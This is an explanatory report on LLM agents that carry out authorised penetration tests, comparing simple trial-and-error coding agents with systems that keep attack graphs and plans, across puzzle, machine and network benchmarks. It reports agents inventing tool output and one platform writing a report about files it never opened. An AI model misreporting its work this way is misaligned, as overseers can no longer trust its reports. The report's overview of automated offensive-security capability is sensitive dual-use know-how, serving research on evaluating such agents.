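# LLM agents in penetration testing: trial and error, planning and the limits set by cost

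## What penetration testing is and how an LLM agent carries it out

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a computer system to find its weaknesses. The tester uses an attacker's methods, then reports what worked so that the owner can fix the weaknesses. *CHECK penetration testing*, a page from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), compares the test to a visit to the doctor, which can reveal high blood pressure before it does harm. Testing requires skills that few people have and many hours of work, so researchers have been trying since 2023 to hand parts of it to large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT.

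### Authorisation and scope

The same commands can be a paid penetration test or a crime, depending on who gave permission. Under the UK's *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, a person commits an offence by making a computer do something with intent to gain access they know is unauthorised. Access is unauthorised if the person has neither the right to control it nor consent from someone with that right. People can disagree about who has that right.

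Two American testers, De Mercurio and Wynn (2026), say in *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* that Iowa's judicial branch hired them to test its computers and buildings, including by entering at night. By their account, six officers at the Dallas County courthouse checked their authorisation and told them they were free to go, but the county sheriff then arrived and had them jailed. They faced felony charges carrying up to seven years in prison. *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard* (Diaz, 2026) records a settlement of $600,000, agreed more than six years after the arrest.

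The usual protection is a written plan that both sides approve before testing starts. NIST, the US standards agency, published a guide to security testing in 2008 that is still a common reference. It calls for a list of the systems that testers may examine and a list of those they must leave alone, such as a payroll database that has to stay running. These lists set the scope of the test. If another company hosts part of the network, that company usually has to consent in writing too. The guide also suggests a one- or two-page memo for testers to show to anyone who challenges them. A companion bulletin, NIST (2008), uses the term "rules of engagement" for the detailed constraints on how the test will run.

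Testers need this paperwork partly for legal reasons and partly because a test launches real attacks at real systems, some of which may break. An experienced tester can lower that risk, but according to the NIST guide, nobody can remove it.

### The phases of a test

Authorities divide the work up differently, but most versions contain these five phases:

1. In reconnaissance, the tester gathers information about the target, such as which machines exist and what services they run.
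2. The tester then looks for weaknesses, by comparing those services with databases of known flaws and with personal experience.
3. Gaining access means exploiting a weakness, which also proves that the weakness is real.
4. From that foothold the tester moves further, towards greater privileges on the same machine or towards other machines within its reach.
5. The final report describes the weaknesses, rates the risk each one poses and explains how to fix them.

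The phases don't follow a strict order. NIST's diagram loops from attack back to discovery because a successful break-in tends to reveal things that were invisible from outside. An account on one server may show the tester three others, and then reconnaissance starts again. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual pattern as a broad search over everything exposed, followed by deeper work on the promising routes. Throughout, the tester has to judge whether each route is still worth the effort. Human testers do this largely by intuition, which makes it hard to automate.

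### Model, agent and scaffold

A language model on its own only takes in and produces text, so it can't contact a server. Developers therefore wrap it in software, called a scaffold, that runs the actions it proposes, keeps its records and sets its limits. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "scaffolding" in much the same sense, for the model's tools and the code that connects them to it. The model and scaffold together form an agent, which acts through tools, receives the results and chooses its next action.

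Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024), in *Cybench*, set out the cycle in three steps:

- **Act:** the model reads the agent's memory and produces a response, which includes an action.
- **Execute:** the scaffold runs that action in the test environment, which changes the environment's state and returns an observation.
- **Update:** the scaffold adds the response and the observation to the memory, and the cycle begins again.

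This trial-and-error loop stops when the agent submits an answer or reaches a limit on the number of rounds. Error messages are observations too, so a failed command can help the agent improve the next one. Every system discussed here contains some version of this loop.

What an agent keeps in memory matters a lot. Zhang and colleagues' agent kept only its original instructions and the last three rounds, so it lost a password that had appeared four rounds earlier unless the model had repeated it in a later response.

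Keeping text short matters because developers pay by the token, the unit in which models read and write. A token is often about the size of a short word or a piece of a longer one. A model also has a context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once, and the output of a single scan can fill a good part of a small one. When the record outgrows the window, the scaffold has to cut or summarise it.

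Most evaluations also set a budget cap, a limit on the money, tokens, steps or time that one attempt may use. For example, *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) set the cap at $2.10 of tokens per attempt for most of the models it tested, and counted any attempt that went over the cap as a failure.

Researchers use the word "agent" inconsistently. In *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026) reviewed 100 papers and found the word applied to everything from one model with a few tools to teams of models with separate planners and critics. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reserves it for systems that work "with little to no human oversight", a definition that excludes the best-known early system in this field.

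### From adviser to autonomous agent

An LLM acting as an adviser proposes a step, and a human decides whether to take it, carries it out and reports the result back to it. An autonomous agent does all of this itself. Using an adviser takes more human labour but also gives humans more control, because a person who knows the scope of the test reviews every suggestion before it can affect the target.

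The early system described in *PentestGPT* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) was an adviser. The paper begins with an experiment in which three chatbots directed tests on 13 practice machines, whose solutions were divided into 182 sub-tasks. Certified human testers followed the chatbots' instructions exactly, even when they could see a mistake. GPT-4 completed five machines and 95 sub-tasks, while Google's Bard completed two machines and GPT-3.5 completed one. The chatbots failed most often because they lost context. Their context windows held between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens, so earlier findings were lost. They also tended to keep working on the service that had come up most recently and miss better openings elsewhere.

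PentestGPT tackled both problems with a written record. One model session maintained a "task tree", an outline of what the tester had tried, what had worked and what remained to do, and picked the next task from it. The task tree was a form of attack tree, a branching record of possible routes to a goal. Separate sessions turned the chosen task into detailed steps and condensed the results. PentestGPT completed 58.6% more sub-tasks than GPT-4 alone. In a further trial on ten then-active machines on HackTheBox, a training platform, it solved four, for a total of $131.50 in model fees. It is hard to say how much the human tester contributed to these results. *Towards Automated Penetration Testing* (2024) cites a published demonstration in which PentestGPT's author worked out, without the model's help, that a firewall was causing a tool to fail.

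Over the next three years, penetration testing systems gradually came to rely less on people. *AutoPentest* (Henke, 2025) let GPT-4o run tests with a high degree of autonomy. It completed 15–25% of the sub-tasks on three machines, only slightly better than a person using the ordinary ChatGPT interface. *APT-Agent* (Li, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) reported that a fully automated system succeeded in 84.29% of attempts, compared with 18.57% for PentestGPT. Both were tested on a single, deliberately vulnerable training machine, so the result is weak evidence of how the system would perform on harder targets. Results on the Cybench benchmark show the change more clearly. In 2024 the best agents, working without hints, solved only tasks that the fastest human team had finished in 11 minutes or less. Kassianik and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 39 of the benchmark's 40 tasks, the hardest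 of which had taken the fastest human team almost 25 hours, and it solved 94.1% of them.

### Four kinds of test

Such a score is meaningful only relative to the target. Researchers use four kinds of target, and the differences between them explain much of the disagreement discussed later in this report.

**Puzzle sets**, known in security as capture the flag, are the least realistic. Each puzzle hides a "flag", a secret string that the agent can obtain only by exploiting a weakness, so a program can grade the answer instantly. XBOW has 104 such tasks on web applications, and most need between one and three steps. Cybench has 40 tasks from four professional-level competitions, covering six fields, from cryptography to digital forensics. Each task is listed with the fastest human team's time, which ranges from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. Many studies report 39 tasks because, as Inspect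 Evals' *Cybench* explains, that widely used version of the benchmark leaves one out over its software licence.

A puzzle leaves out most of the search because its designer has guaranteed that a solution exists, usually along a single path. It typically tests one skill in isolation. A model may also have read the solution in training. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk on how the UK's AI Security Institute builds its tests, the speaker notes that competitors publish their solutions online.

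**Single vulnerable machines** are closer to the real job. The agent starts with little more than an address and has to get from reconnaissance to full control. PentestGPT's 13 machines are the standard example, and the harder ones contain what testers call rabbit holes, services that look vulnerable but lead nowhere. There is no surrounding network, so the agent can't move on to other machines. Every machine also has a way in, so the 2023 benchmark by Deng and colleagues couldn't measure how often a system raises a false alarm, which matters to a paying client almost as much as the break-ins.

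**Multi-machine ranges**, or cyber ranges, are simulated networks built for attack and defence exercises, so an agent that crashes a server in one doesn't disrupt a real business. GOAD, short for Game of Active Directory, has five machines in several linked Windows domains. Many companies use Active Directory, a Microsoft system, to manage accounts and permissions, so a password from one machine may well work on another. A successful attack on GOAD takes a chain of five to ten steps. Deng and colleagues (2026) consider GOAD the closest current benchmark to a real company network, though it leaves out time pressure and social engineering, which means tricking staff into giving away access. The AI Security Institute also runs ranges that imitate company networks and critical infrastructure.

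**Live networks**, unlike all of the above, may have no exploitable weakness. If there is one, it may be anywhere among a very large number of ordinary machines. The client's rules may also forbid certain techniques or restrict testing to certain hours. Nobody knows the full list of weaknesses, so nobody can say what share of them the agent found. Because commercial test reports are confidential, other researchers can rarely check or repeat the work.

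### The open question

Nobody in this field disputes the trial-and-error loop. The disagreement is about what else an agent needs.

One view is that a strong model needs very little scaffolding. A plain agent, meaning a general coding agent with no security-specific scaffold, already reads its errors and adjusts. Some context windows now hold a million tokens, so the task tree of 2023 may have compensated for a weakness that models no longer have. The other view is that a bigger window is not enough for an agent to decide where to focus its effort. It still needs an explicit record of the target, perhaps a knowledge graph that links machines, services and accounts, and a plan for choosing which routes to pursue and which to drop. PentestGPT v2, the 2026 successor to the original, is based on this second view.

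The budget complicates both positions. An agent with a large budget can try five approaches that fail before it finds one that works, whereas an agent under a tight cap may run out of money on the second. Yet keeping records and making plans also uses tokens, and on a short task this may not improve the result. The questions are therefore whether a general loop with a strong model is enough, and how much the answer depends on the budget for each attempt.

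## The case for trial and error with a general agent

People who think a strong model needs little scaffolding base their argument on the trial-and-error loop. In an ordinary programming task, for example, the loop can turn a wrong guess into a right one.

Suppose someone asks a coding agent for the average temperature in a file of weather readings. The agent writes a short script, which stops with an error because the file has no column called "temperature". The agent can tell from the message that its guess was wrong and that the column names are worth checking next. It finds the right column, "temp_c", and runs the script again. This time the script stops at row 212, where somebody typed "n/a" instead of a number. The agent changes the script to skip such rows, and the third run prints an average of 14.2.

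The agent made no plan and started without knowing the column's name or that a reading was missing. It succeeded because each error message was specific and another try cost almost nothing. But if half the readings had been in Fahrenheit, the script would have printed a wrong average with no error, and the agent would probably have stopped there. Much of the argument about trial and error in penetration testing depends on how often mistakes produce specific errors rather than going unnoticed, as the mixed units would have.

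### Early loops

In *Getting pwn'd by AI*, Happe and Cito (2023) connected GPT-3.5 to a deliberately vulnerable Linux machine, where it had an ordinary user account. The task was privilege escalation, which means gaining administrator access from a limited account. In an endless loop, their script prompted the model for a command, ran it on the machine and put the output into the next prompt. There was no planner, and the model's only memory was the recent output that fitted into a window of about 4,000 tokens.

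This was enough to routinely gain administrator rights on a machine that could be compromised in several ways. Results varied a lot between runs. Happe and Cito attributed this to the model fixating on one aspect of the system, which they had also seen inexperienced human testers do. The model occasionally proposed running a script that didn't exist. It also requested lists of promising files and then didn't use them.

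The follow-up, *LLMs as Hackers* (Happe, Kaplan and Cito, 2023; revised until 2025), was a harder test that gave the models 60 rounds on each of 12 machines with one weakness each. With a history of about 8,000 tokens, GPT-4-Turbo solved four machines, GPT-3.5-Turbo two and the smallest model, Llama 3 8B, none. A professional tester solved nine.

Replacing the raw history with a short summary that the model kept up to date raised GPT-4-Turbo's score from four solved machines to eight. Separately, enlarging the context window to 128,000 tokens and doubling the number of rounds also raised it from four to eight, but the summary cost about a seventh as much per solved machine.

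A year later, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) argued for simplicity more directly in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*. They used InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 puzzles at high-school level, of which a system with purpose-built interactive tools had recently solved 72. Their agent simply wrote down a thought, took an action, and repeated. They kept 85 of the puzzles, and the agent solved 81 of those, or 95%.

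That comparison needs some discounting because the 95% is a combined rate over five attempts per puzzle and excludes 15 puzzles that the researchers considered unsolvable in their set-up, most of them because they depended on unavailable internet resources. Some answers may also have been in the training data. When the researchers told the agent to submit answers without doing the work, it got nine right, though seven of those puzzles looked easy enough to solve almost at once.

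On short puzzles, the model mattered more than the plan. The best version of the agent solved 81 puzzles using a loop and a plan that a stronger model wrote partway through each attempt. Without the plan, the agent solved 78. With the plan but a smaller model running the loop, it solved 71. A design that explored several branches and kept the most promising did no better than the simple version.

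The loop has changed little since 2023, despite large changes in the models used in it. *Cochise* (2026), which presents a scaffold for penetration testing research, describes how simpler scaffolds with more capable models gradually replaced complex early ones. Researchers also no longer have to write the loop themselves, because general coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex already inspect files, write and run code, and revise it.

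### The argument for generality

The argument starts from the idea that an agent can learn from its errors. A refused login, a missing file or a rejected option gives it information about the target that it couldn't have had beforehand. Kobayashi, Fuchi and colleagues (2025), in *Construction and Evaluation of LLM-based agents for Semi-Autonomous penetration testing*, saw this happen with GPT-4o on one practice machine rated easy. The system left the login details out of its first attempt at one step, then corrected the step using the error and information it had looked up. It also often got tasks with several commands wrong at first, and fixed them by searching for the relevant instructions. A person approved each command before it ran.

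The same trial also shows a limit of this approach. Once inside the machine, the system had to find useful files among many directories, and its long process of trial and error made this harder. Opening the wrong directory produces a list of files rather than an error, and the list gives almost no indication of which directory to open next. Kobayashi and colleagues concluded that a knowledge graph might help.

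*Baselines Before Architecture* (Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary, 2026) points out that much of the work in testing web applications is programming. A tester sends a request, reads the response and adjusts the next request. A script can do this with a loop that tries variations, a text search that finds the relevant part of a response, and a variable that holds a value for a later step. On this view, scripts already do some of the work for which other researchers build a special memory or a team of agents, and a coding agent writes scripts anyway.

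This argument is convincing for the kind of task Dhakal and colleagues had in mind, the XBOW web puzzles. It is less clear that it holds for a company network, where the tester may spend days deciding which of a hundred machines is worth writing a script for. Dhakal and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

A general loop also improves with each better model because it isn't tailored to a particular one. When Dhakal and colleagues replaced GPT-5 with GPT-5.5 in an otherwise unchanged Codex, its average single-attempt success rate on XBOW rose from about 67% to 92%.

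The boldest claim is that components added to an agent only make up for weaknesses that later models lose. *Cochise* asks whether security scaffolds are "a transient artifact of insufficient models" or a permanent need. One toolkit, Incalmo, has already become less necessary. It lets a model state a general intention, such as scanning a network, and translates it into exact commands. In June 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported on tests in ten simulated networks, most of them with dozens of machines. No model completed a full attack on any of them without Incalmo, but models using it succeeded on nine. By January 2026 Anthropic was reporting that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could succeed on a minority of the networks with standard tools alone.

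Not every component added to an agent merely compensates for a weak model. In the 12-machine test by Happe and colleagues, the running summary doubled the score of GPT-4-Turbo, the strongest model. It did nothing for GPT-3.5-Turbo, and the larger Llama 3 model's score fell from three machines to one. If summaries only made up for weakness, the weaker models should have gained the most. Writing a good summary evidently takes ability too, so some kinds of structure may become more useful as models improve.

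### Where the loop goes wrong

In the early studies, many informative error messages did not change what the models did. GPT-3.5-Turbo kept using a command that failed every time with a message that the account lacked permission. GPT-4-Turbo failed to run a Python script because the program on that machine was named "python3" instead of "python". Happe and colleagues also found that models often added an instruction to discard error messages, which removed feedback that trial and error depends on.

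All the models tested repeated nearly identical commands. Llama 3 8B was the extreme case, using 369 of its 720 rounds for file searches. Only 30% of its responses were in the form the scaffold required, and many of the rest called functions that did not exist.

False beliefs about the current state are harder to correct, because the target's output may never contradict them. In one run, GPT-4-Turbo altered a scheduled task in a way that would have given it administrator rights when the task next ran. It checked before the task had run, found nothing, and spent the remaining 35 rounds on other things without checking again. The loop treats the output that follows an action as its result, which is wrong when the effect is delayed.

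An agent can also mistake plausible output for proof. Turtayev and colleagues describe an agent that used a web address from a different puzzle, found a genuine flag there and submitted it. The flag looked valid, and only the automatic grader, which a client's network doesn't have, showed that it was the wrong one.

**AutoPentest.** Several of these faults appeared together in the AutoPentest trial, which Henke ran in June 2024 and published in May 2025. The system used GPT-4o, with a planner that wrote and revised the plan, a supervisor that assigned the steps, and specialised workers that carried them out in their own loops. Henke chose three machines rated easy and released after the model's training data ended, and allowed two hours on each. For comparison, a person pasted commands from ChatGPT into a terminal without changing them. Counting the best run on each machine, AutoPentest completed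 one more of the 63 sub-tasks than ChatGPT did.

Workers sometimes kept repeating a task without reporting back. One such run cost $41.10, out of $96.20 for all ten. The planner couldn't step in because it revised its plan only after a worker had finished or given up. Workers also acted as if they were already inside the target when they were still on the testing machine, and sometimes looked for the flag there. Henke often saw the system identify the right next step and then fail to carry it out. This favours the generalists a little, since a better plan would not have helped.

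Huang, Dave and colleagues give the most systematic count of such faults in *From Capabilities to Performance* (September 2025). They tested six systems on 14 practice machines, each divided into 8 to 22 sub-tasks. Three were chat models used directly: GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The other three, PentestGPT, AutoAttacker and PenHeal, divided the work among modules that all ran on GPT-4. People stepped in when a system got stuck, so the count covers faults that remained even with human help.

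| Reason for failure | GPT-4 | Claude | Gemini | AutoAttacker | PentestGPT | PenHeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck in a loop | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Syntax errors | 8% | 8% | 15% | 15% | 3% | 2% |
| Misused or misread a tool | 8% | 5% | 20% | 18% | 8% | 5% |
| Lost track of earlier findings | 5% | 5% | 15% | 18% | 8% | 3% |

These are four of the twelve reasons in the catalogue. Gemini's percentages across all twelve add up to 210, so they can't be shares of a single total, and small differences between systems mean little. Even so, GPT-4 never got stuck in a loop when people used it directly, but it did inside AutoAttacker, which suggests that added parts can create faults as well as fix them.

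Huang and colleagues also estimated that unclear prompts caused 57% of invented and malformed commands, and that prompts with no stopping condition caused 68% of loops. If they are right, a better model would not remove most of the loops unless it could work out for itself when to stop. They found that malformed commands persisted even when the system was given corrective feedback, which is a problem for approaches that rely on an agent learning from its errors.

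The paper's overall completion rates are less reliable. It gives 72.7% for GPT-4 alone and 52.1% for PenHeal. The 72.7% is the average of GPT-4's scores in seven categories of task, but the same average for PenHeal is 73.3%, so the overall rates don't show that the simpler system did better. All six systems scored zero in one category, intercepting live traffic between other machines, because an agent that acts, waits for text and then thinks is too slow for it.

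### Whether newer models recover better

These results describe old models. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and GPT-4o from 2024, and OpenAI has since replaced both several times. Even Deng and colleagues, who argue for more structure, note that agents meet similar limits in software engineering and web navigation. If the weaknesses are not specific to penetration testing, general improvements in models may remove them.

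The evidence so far is consistent with this reply but doesn't establish it. In the XBOW runs by Dhakal and colleagues, GPT-5.5 solved more tasks than GPT-5.2 with about a third of the tokens, and its median attempt took 54 seconds, compared with 106 for GPT-5.2. Recovering quickly from errors would produce these figures, but so would making fewer errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 may be an example of the latter. Its success in one simulated network came from a gain in knowledge and had little to do with trial and error. According to botwerks' *claude's getting better at evil* (2026), it recognised a publicly known flaw and immediately wrote working code for it, without looking anything up or revising.

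To tell the two apart, researchers could give an older and a newer model the same half-finished attempt, stopped just after a failed action, with the same scaffold and remaining budget. They could count how often each model changes its approach instead of repeating itself, how many actions it needs to recover, and how often it finishes the task. Some of the planted mistakes should produce no error message. For example, a note in the history could say that the agent is logged in to a machine when it isn't. The tasks would have to be new, so that researchers don't mistake a remembered solution for a recovery. Dhakal and colleagues logged the commands and output of every run, which could supply part of such a count. Their paper reports solved tasks, costs, tokens and times, but not recoveries.

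## The case for keeping an explicit record and plan

An agent can recover from every error and still fail the test because it spent its budget on the wrong machine or lost a password it had found earlier. Researchers who favour more structure therefore want an agent to keep a written record of the target and use it to decide what to do next. Their systems differ in what that record contains.

### Four kinds of record

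For example, a small company network might have three machines. Only the web server is visible from the internet. The web server can contact the file server, and only the file server can contact the database, which the tester is trying to reach. An account called "reports" can log in to the database, and its password is in a file on the web server.

| Record | What it might contain for this network |
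|---|---|
| Task list | Examine the web server (done). Examine the file server (to do). Log in to the database (to do). |
| Attack tree | The goal, reaching the database, sits at the top. Below it is a branch for each possible route: straight from the web server (tried, failed) or through the file server (not tried). |
| Attack graph | Conditions, and the steps they make possible. Control of the file server and the password for "reports" together allow a login to the database. |
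| Knowledge graph | Facts as linked items. The web server connects to the file server. The "reports" account works on the database. A file on the web server contains the account's password. |

A task list is easy to keep up to date, but it doesn't show which tasks depend on others. An attack tree does better, because every branch leads towards the goal. But one password may be useful on several branches, and the agent then has to copy it to each of them. In an attack graph, the password appears once, with a link to every step that needs it. A knowledge graph describes the network, including facts that aren't useful yet, but it contains no plan, so the agent has to work out the routes from it.

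Real systems mix these forms. PentestGPT's 2023 task tree was somewhere between a task list and an attack tree. *PentestEval* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) shows it as numbered tasks and sub-tasks in plain text, each with a status such as "to-do" or "completed".

Attack graphs are much older than LLM agents. Traditional tools derive them by logic from a set of facts about the target and a set of rules for which conditions make which attack steps possible (*Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting*, 2026). *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents* (2026) describes such tools as a big advance in automation that still depended on fixed rules and human supervision. They also suited defenders better than attackers. According to *PentestAgent* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the early planners assumed a complete view of the network and certainty about what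 each action would do. An agent in a penetration test has neither, so it has to build its graph as it goes.

### Filling the record and correcting it

The first entries in the record come from reconnaissance. In the example, the agent starts with only the web server. After breaking in, it finds the password file, which mentions a database, and notices a connection to a file server. The record now contains three machines, one account, one connection and a guess that the account will open the database.

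An agent guesses that a password it has found will open a database, and tests the guess by trying to log in from a web server. It gets no reply, so either the password is wrong or the web server has no connection to the database. If the agent records that the password doesn't work, it discards its most valuable finding. If it records only that the web server can't reach the database, it keeps the password and looks for a machine that can. It later gains control of the file server, tries the same password from there and gets in.

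In this example, the agent makes most of its progress through trial and error. The record matters because the agent finds the password some time before it can use it. What the agent writes down after a failure also matters, because a careless conclusion can lead it to rule out the right route for the rest of the test.

### Why keep it outside the context window

A plain agent already has a kind of record in its context window. Shen and colleagues give examples of what can happen when that record is cut. In one, a model recommended a full scan of the target during the first stage of a test, received the results, and then recommended the same scan in the second stage. In another, a model that had identified the target's operating system and address later told the user to find them.

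An agent can't easily detect this kind of loss. Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic Security* that, to a model, forgotten material looks exactly like material that never existed. Their own testing platform once wrote a report whose final section contradicted its earlier evidence and described files it had never opened. No error message appeared, so the platform had no feedback with which to correct itself by trial and error.

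Noumi and colleagues also calculate that if each phase of a test adds 28,000 tokens of output and reasoning, a context window of 200,000 tokens overflows in fewer than seven phases. By the same arithmetic, a window of one million tokens lasts for about 35. These calculations use assumed figures and give some support to both sides. A bigger window postpones the problem considerably, but a bigger target also produces more output to fill it.

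An LLM's performance may fall well before its context window is full. In their work on PentestGPT v2, Deng and colleagues gave three models 50 short instructions from a penetration test, each preceded by varying amounts of realistic scan results and session history. The models followed 61% of the instructions correctly when the window was 80% full, compared with 78% when it was 60% full and 94% when it was less full. The most common error was ignoring relevant earlier information, followed by inventing tool output. All three models date from 2024, and current ones may do better.

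Summaries save space, and the running summary that Happe and colleagues gave GPT-4-Turbo doubled its score. But an agent on a long test has to summarise its own summaries, and it loses a little detail each time. If each round preserved 90% of the important facts, only about 35% would be left after ten rounds. To deal with this, one system in *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026) compresses the older conversation but stores key facts and evidence in a separate graph that isn't compressed.

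*Thinking in Graphs* (2026) goes further, arguing that a graph database can find chains of facts that a model would otherwise have to pick out from thousands in a long transcript. An ordinary search of the database finds the shortest route between two points in milliseconds and gives the same result every time. In the paper's case study, a single search returns a route of eight steps. This is a real advantage, but the search can succeed only after the agent has discovered and correctly recorded all eight links, which is the harder part of the job. The paper also proposes attaching the database to an unmodified general coding agent, so someone could accept most of the argument for general agents and still want one of them to keep a graph.

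### Intentest, a system built around a graph

In *Staying on the Attack Path*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built and tested a system of this kind, called Intentest. Its graph contains facts that an agent has verified on the target and "intents", which are next steps that follow from one or more of those facts. If a step succeeds, it adds new facts to the graph. The graph is therefore a cross between a knowledge graph and an attack graph.

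The software rejects any intent that isn't linked to a verified fact, which is meant to stop agents from pursuing ideas they made up. Several agents can work on the same target without communicating, because each can see in the graph which steps the others have claimed. Another component compares the current situation with a library of past attacks and suggests what to try next.

The researchers compared Intentest with five other systems on web puzzles from real competitions. All six used the same model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, with at most 40 rounds per puzzle. Two of the rivals matter most here. VulnBot is a team of specialised agents that share their notes as plain text, and Claude Code is Anthropic's general coding agent. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of solved puzzles:

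| Difficulty | Intentest | VulnBot | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (11 puzzles) | 11 | 8 | 9 |
| Medium (11) | 10 | 4 | 5 |
| Hard (12) | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| All (34) | 30 (88.2%) | 15 (44.1%) | 14 (41.2%) |

The gap widens with difficulty, as one would expect if a record mattered most on long tasks. Wang and colleagues conclude that the graph was the decisive factor, but they never ran Intentest without it. They instead removed the component that suggests next steps, and Intentest solved exactly the same puzzles but needed an average of 11 rounds per success instead of 7. This rules out the possibility that Intentest won only because it had a library of past attacks to draw on. It doesn't separate the effect of the graph from that of the software that divides up the work and saves partial findings when a task runs out of time, because VulnBot and Claude Code lack both.

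Claude Code solved none of the hard puzzles, but this result is hard to interpret because its instructions allowed it to give up. It stopped after an average of 20.5 of the 40 rounds allowed, while Intentest averaged 31.7 rounds on the hard puzzles it failed. Claude Code might have solved some of the hard puzzles if it had continued longer.

One of the hard puzzles also shows that recording a fact is not enough if nothing leads the agent to look at it again. Early in the attempt, the agents discovered that the target's source code had leaked. The version of Intentest without suggestions still had its graph, but it failed to connect the leak with anything it found later and spent many rounds on pages that had no weakness. The full version identified the target as based on an open-source program and compared the leaked code with the public version, which quickly narrowed the search.

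### PentestGPT v2's study of failed runs

Wang and colleagues assumed that agents fail because they forget and drift off course. Deng and colleagues had tried to measure how often this happens. They ran five existing systems on the XBOW puzzles, the 13 practice machines of the PentestGPT benchmark and GOAD, the network of five Windows machines. Two researchers then separately sorted 200 failed runs, 40 from each system, by cause and settled their disagreements afterward.

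The researchers mainly distinguished between failures of capability and failures of planning. They counted a failure as a lack of capability if the agent described the right attack but couldn't carry it out, and as a planning failure if the agent had already shown that its tools and knowledge were adequate but still searched badly.

| Kind | What went wrong | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Capability (42%) | Missing tool or incorrect command | 26% |
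| | Misread output or lack of knowledge | 16% |
| Planning (58%) | Forgot earlier findings | 18% |
| | Committed too early to one route | 16% |
| | Kept gathering information without acting on it | 12% |
| | Completed separate steps but failed to connect them | 12% |

The mix of failures depended heavily on the length of the task. On XBOW's short puzzles, 68% of failures came from a lack of capability, while on GOAD, where attacks are longer, 79% were planning failures.

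This may explain some of the disagreement in the field. Researchers who work with short web puzzles, as Dhakal and colleagues did with XBOW, will mostly see agents that lack a tool or get a command wrong. They will reasonably conclude that the agents need a better model or a better tool.

Deng and colleagues tested one half of their diagnosis directly by giving PentestGPT the tool documentation it had lacked. Its score on XBOW rose from 27% to 38%, which suggests that missing documentation caused at least some of the capability failures.

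Planning failures are harder to check. When an agent fails to use a password it found earlier, a reader of the log may be unable to tell whether the password had dropped out of its context or was still there and a better model would have used it. The people who classified the failures also had a remedy for planning failures in mind. *From Assistant to Agent* (2026) leaves less room for judgement by setting milestones in advance for 20 tasks, so that researchers can identify which of five phases a run had reached when it failed. This locates a failure more reliably, but someone still has to work out why it happened.

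### Judging when to explore, commit or give up

In the view of Deng and colleagues, all four planning failures have the same cause: the agent can't tell how difficult a route is while it is following it. It can't tell whether success is 3 steps away or 30, so it has no good reason to stop or to carry on. In place of a human tester's intuition, PentestGPT v2 uses four estimates for each route:

- **Remaining distance:** how many more steps the route seems to need.
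- **Strength of evidence:** how well the findings so far support it. A login that works counts for more than a software version that might have a flaw.
- **Memory load:** how much of the context window the agent has already used.
- **Past success:** how often earlier attempts on the same route have worked.

The agent gathers more information before committing to a route that looks difficult, and attacks if the route looks easy. For routes in between, the model decides for itself after seeing the estimates. The agent drops a route that still looks very difficult after repeated attempts.

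Ordinary software outside the model stores the attack tree of these routes and a record of all the machines, services, accounts and open sessions found so far. When the agent takes over a machine, that machine becomes the starting point for new routes, and any new password becomes available for every route where it might help, including ones the agent had dropped. In the three-machine example, the agent could abandon the database after getting no reply and still come back to it from the file server with the password.

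The model's estimates of the remaining distance are rough. In a trial on 50 recorded runs, they were off by 4.2 steps on average, which is a large error when a whole attack on GOAD takes five to ten steps. The model was much better at ranking routes from shortest to longest, with a rank correlation of 0.71 (where 1 would be a perfect ordering), so PentestGPT v2 relies on the ranking. This is enough for choosing between two routes, but less helpful for deciding whether the best available route is worth pursuing.

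On the 13 practice machines, the original PentestGPT followed about three routes per machine and switched after an average of 12.4 steps. PentestGPT v2 followed almost eight and switched after 5.1. On a machine called Falafel, the original system made 47 failed attempts to crack a password and never tried another way in. PentestGPT v2 also started with the password, but repeated failures led it to examine how the site checked logins, and it found a flaw there that made cracking the password unnecessary.

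### What PentestGPT v2 achieved

With Claude Opus 4.5, PentestGPT v2 solved 91% of the XBOW puzzles in the best of three trials and 89% on average. The four older systems solved at most 61% with any of the three models tested. PentestGPT v2 took full control of 12 of the 13 practice machines, against 9 for the best rival. On GOAD, it took over four of the five machines in all three trials, and no rival took over more than two. It also found a route to the fifth but ran out of tokens before completing it.

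The rivals kept their original tools, so these gaps partly reflect better tools rather than better planning. When Deng and colleagues added the components one at a time to a basic agent using GPT-5.2, the new tools raised its XBOW score from 54% to 68% but made no difference on GOAD. The planner and the memory store then added one GOAD machine each, taking the total from two to four. This fits the diagnosis well, but the difference is only two machines on a single practice network, and the comparison did not hold enough constant to be like-for-like.

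The paper also reports that adding the difficulty estimates reduced planning failures from 58% to 27%, while capability failures stayed the same. This would be the most direct evidence for the diagnosis, but the percentages are hard to interpret. The 58% was a share of failed runs, and capability failures made up the other 42%, so if planning failures fell to 27% of all failures, capability failures would have to rise to 73%. The figures are consistent if Deng and colleagues repeated the same 200 runs and about 31% of them succeeded. The paper mentions the result only in its introduction, with no table or description of the experiment, so it deserves less weight than the GOAD results.

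In a live competition on HackTheBox in 2025, the system attempted 13 newly released machines for which no published solutions existed. It completed ten, which put it in the top 100 of 8,036 participants. It succeeded on all eight easy and medium machines, two of the three hard ones and neither of the two rated "insane", the top category. This is strong evidence that the whole system works on machines it can't have seen before. It is weaker evidence that planning helps, because the paper reports no competition run of the same agent without its planner.

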